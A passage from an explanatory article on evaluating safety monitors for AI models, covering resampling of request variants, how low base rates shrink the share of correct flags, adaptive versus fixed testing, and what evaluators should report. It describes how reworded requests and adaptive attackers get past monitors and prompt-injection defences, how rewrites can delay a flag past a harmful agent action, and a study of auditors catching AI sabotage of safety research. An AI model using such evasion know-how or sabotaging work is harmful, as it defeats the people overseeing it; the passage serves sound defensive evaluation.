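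The forms of one item are not independent evidence, so 370 requests in five forms each should count as 370 items, not 1,850. To estimate the uncertainty in recall, *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) resamples its 12 base items, keeping all six variants of each together. The resulting intervals are wider than if all 72 texts were treated as independent, but they reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

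### How many flags are correct?

Higher recall may do little to reduce the number of false alarms per real case. The table shows an invented example of a million messages, in which one in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor's false positive rate is 1%. The recall figures are roughly those of Qwen3Guard on indirect requests that Gemma answers, before and after Karne trained the monitor on matched rewrites.

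| Recall | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 26 | 9,999 | 0.26% |
| 0.89 | 89 | 9,999 | 0.88% |

The better monitor catches more than three times as many harmful messages, which may well be worth having. But reviewers still have to read about 113 flagged messages for each harmful one they find. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. A test on 10,000 harmless messages couldn't confirm a rate that low, because even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.03%, and then only 23% of flags would be correct.

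Test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful cases than real traffic does, which makes a monitor's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones, so 64% of their flags were correct. If only 1% of cases were sabotaged and the auditors flagged each kind at the same rate, 1.6% of their flags would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore reports recall at a limited false positive rate and avoids F1, which depends on how common harmful cases are in the test.

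### When the adversary adapts

Performance on a fixed set of rewrites, like performance on a month of ordinary messages, is a poor predictor of how a monitor will perform against an adversary who reacts to it. The developer may also have used the same published rewrites in training, in which case a good score is little evidence that the monitor can handle new ones.

Adaptive testing can overturn good results from fixed tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adversaries who adapted to them. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most had failure rates near zero in their original evaluations. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found adaptive failure rates of up to 50% for defences that had done well on fixed tests. But its adaptive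 tests used 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, while its fixed tests used 420, so part of the difference may come from the choice of cases.

Fixed tests remain useful because they are repeatable. A developer can run the same texts on two monitors, or on one monitor before and after an update, and attribute any difference larger than the noise to the change in monitor. Adaptive results depend on the testers' skill and effort, and a failed search doesn't prove that no wording would work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes recording how many harmful requests each tester fulfils as they spend more time. The developer can then estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, which is more informative than a pass or a fail.

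### What to report

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, advises developers to begin by stating what a safeguard must prevent, whom it must stop and what they are assuming. For a test of dependence on form, the results should also include:

- the forms, how the testers made them, and how many failed the check on meaning;
- the monitor's version, its settings and the date of the test;
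- the threshold and the harmless messages used to set it;
- recall and the false positive rate for each form, along with the union and the number of forms behind it;
- the noise rate and the number of repeats;
- recall on the requests that the protected model would answer;
- what any adaptive testers knew about the monitor, and how long they had.

For monitors of AI agents, the timing of flags matters too. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first flag comes after the agent has committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the harm. A rewrite could delay the flag past that action without changing the final verdict, so a test that checked only final verdicts would not detect the delay.

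Testers should also name any monitor they could not test adaptively, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does for the one defence that was too expensive to test that way. Otherwise readers may take a good score on fixed rewrites as evidence that the monitor can withstand an adversary.
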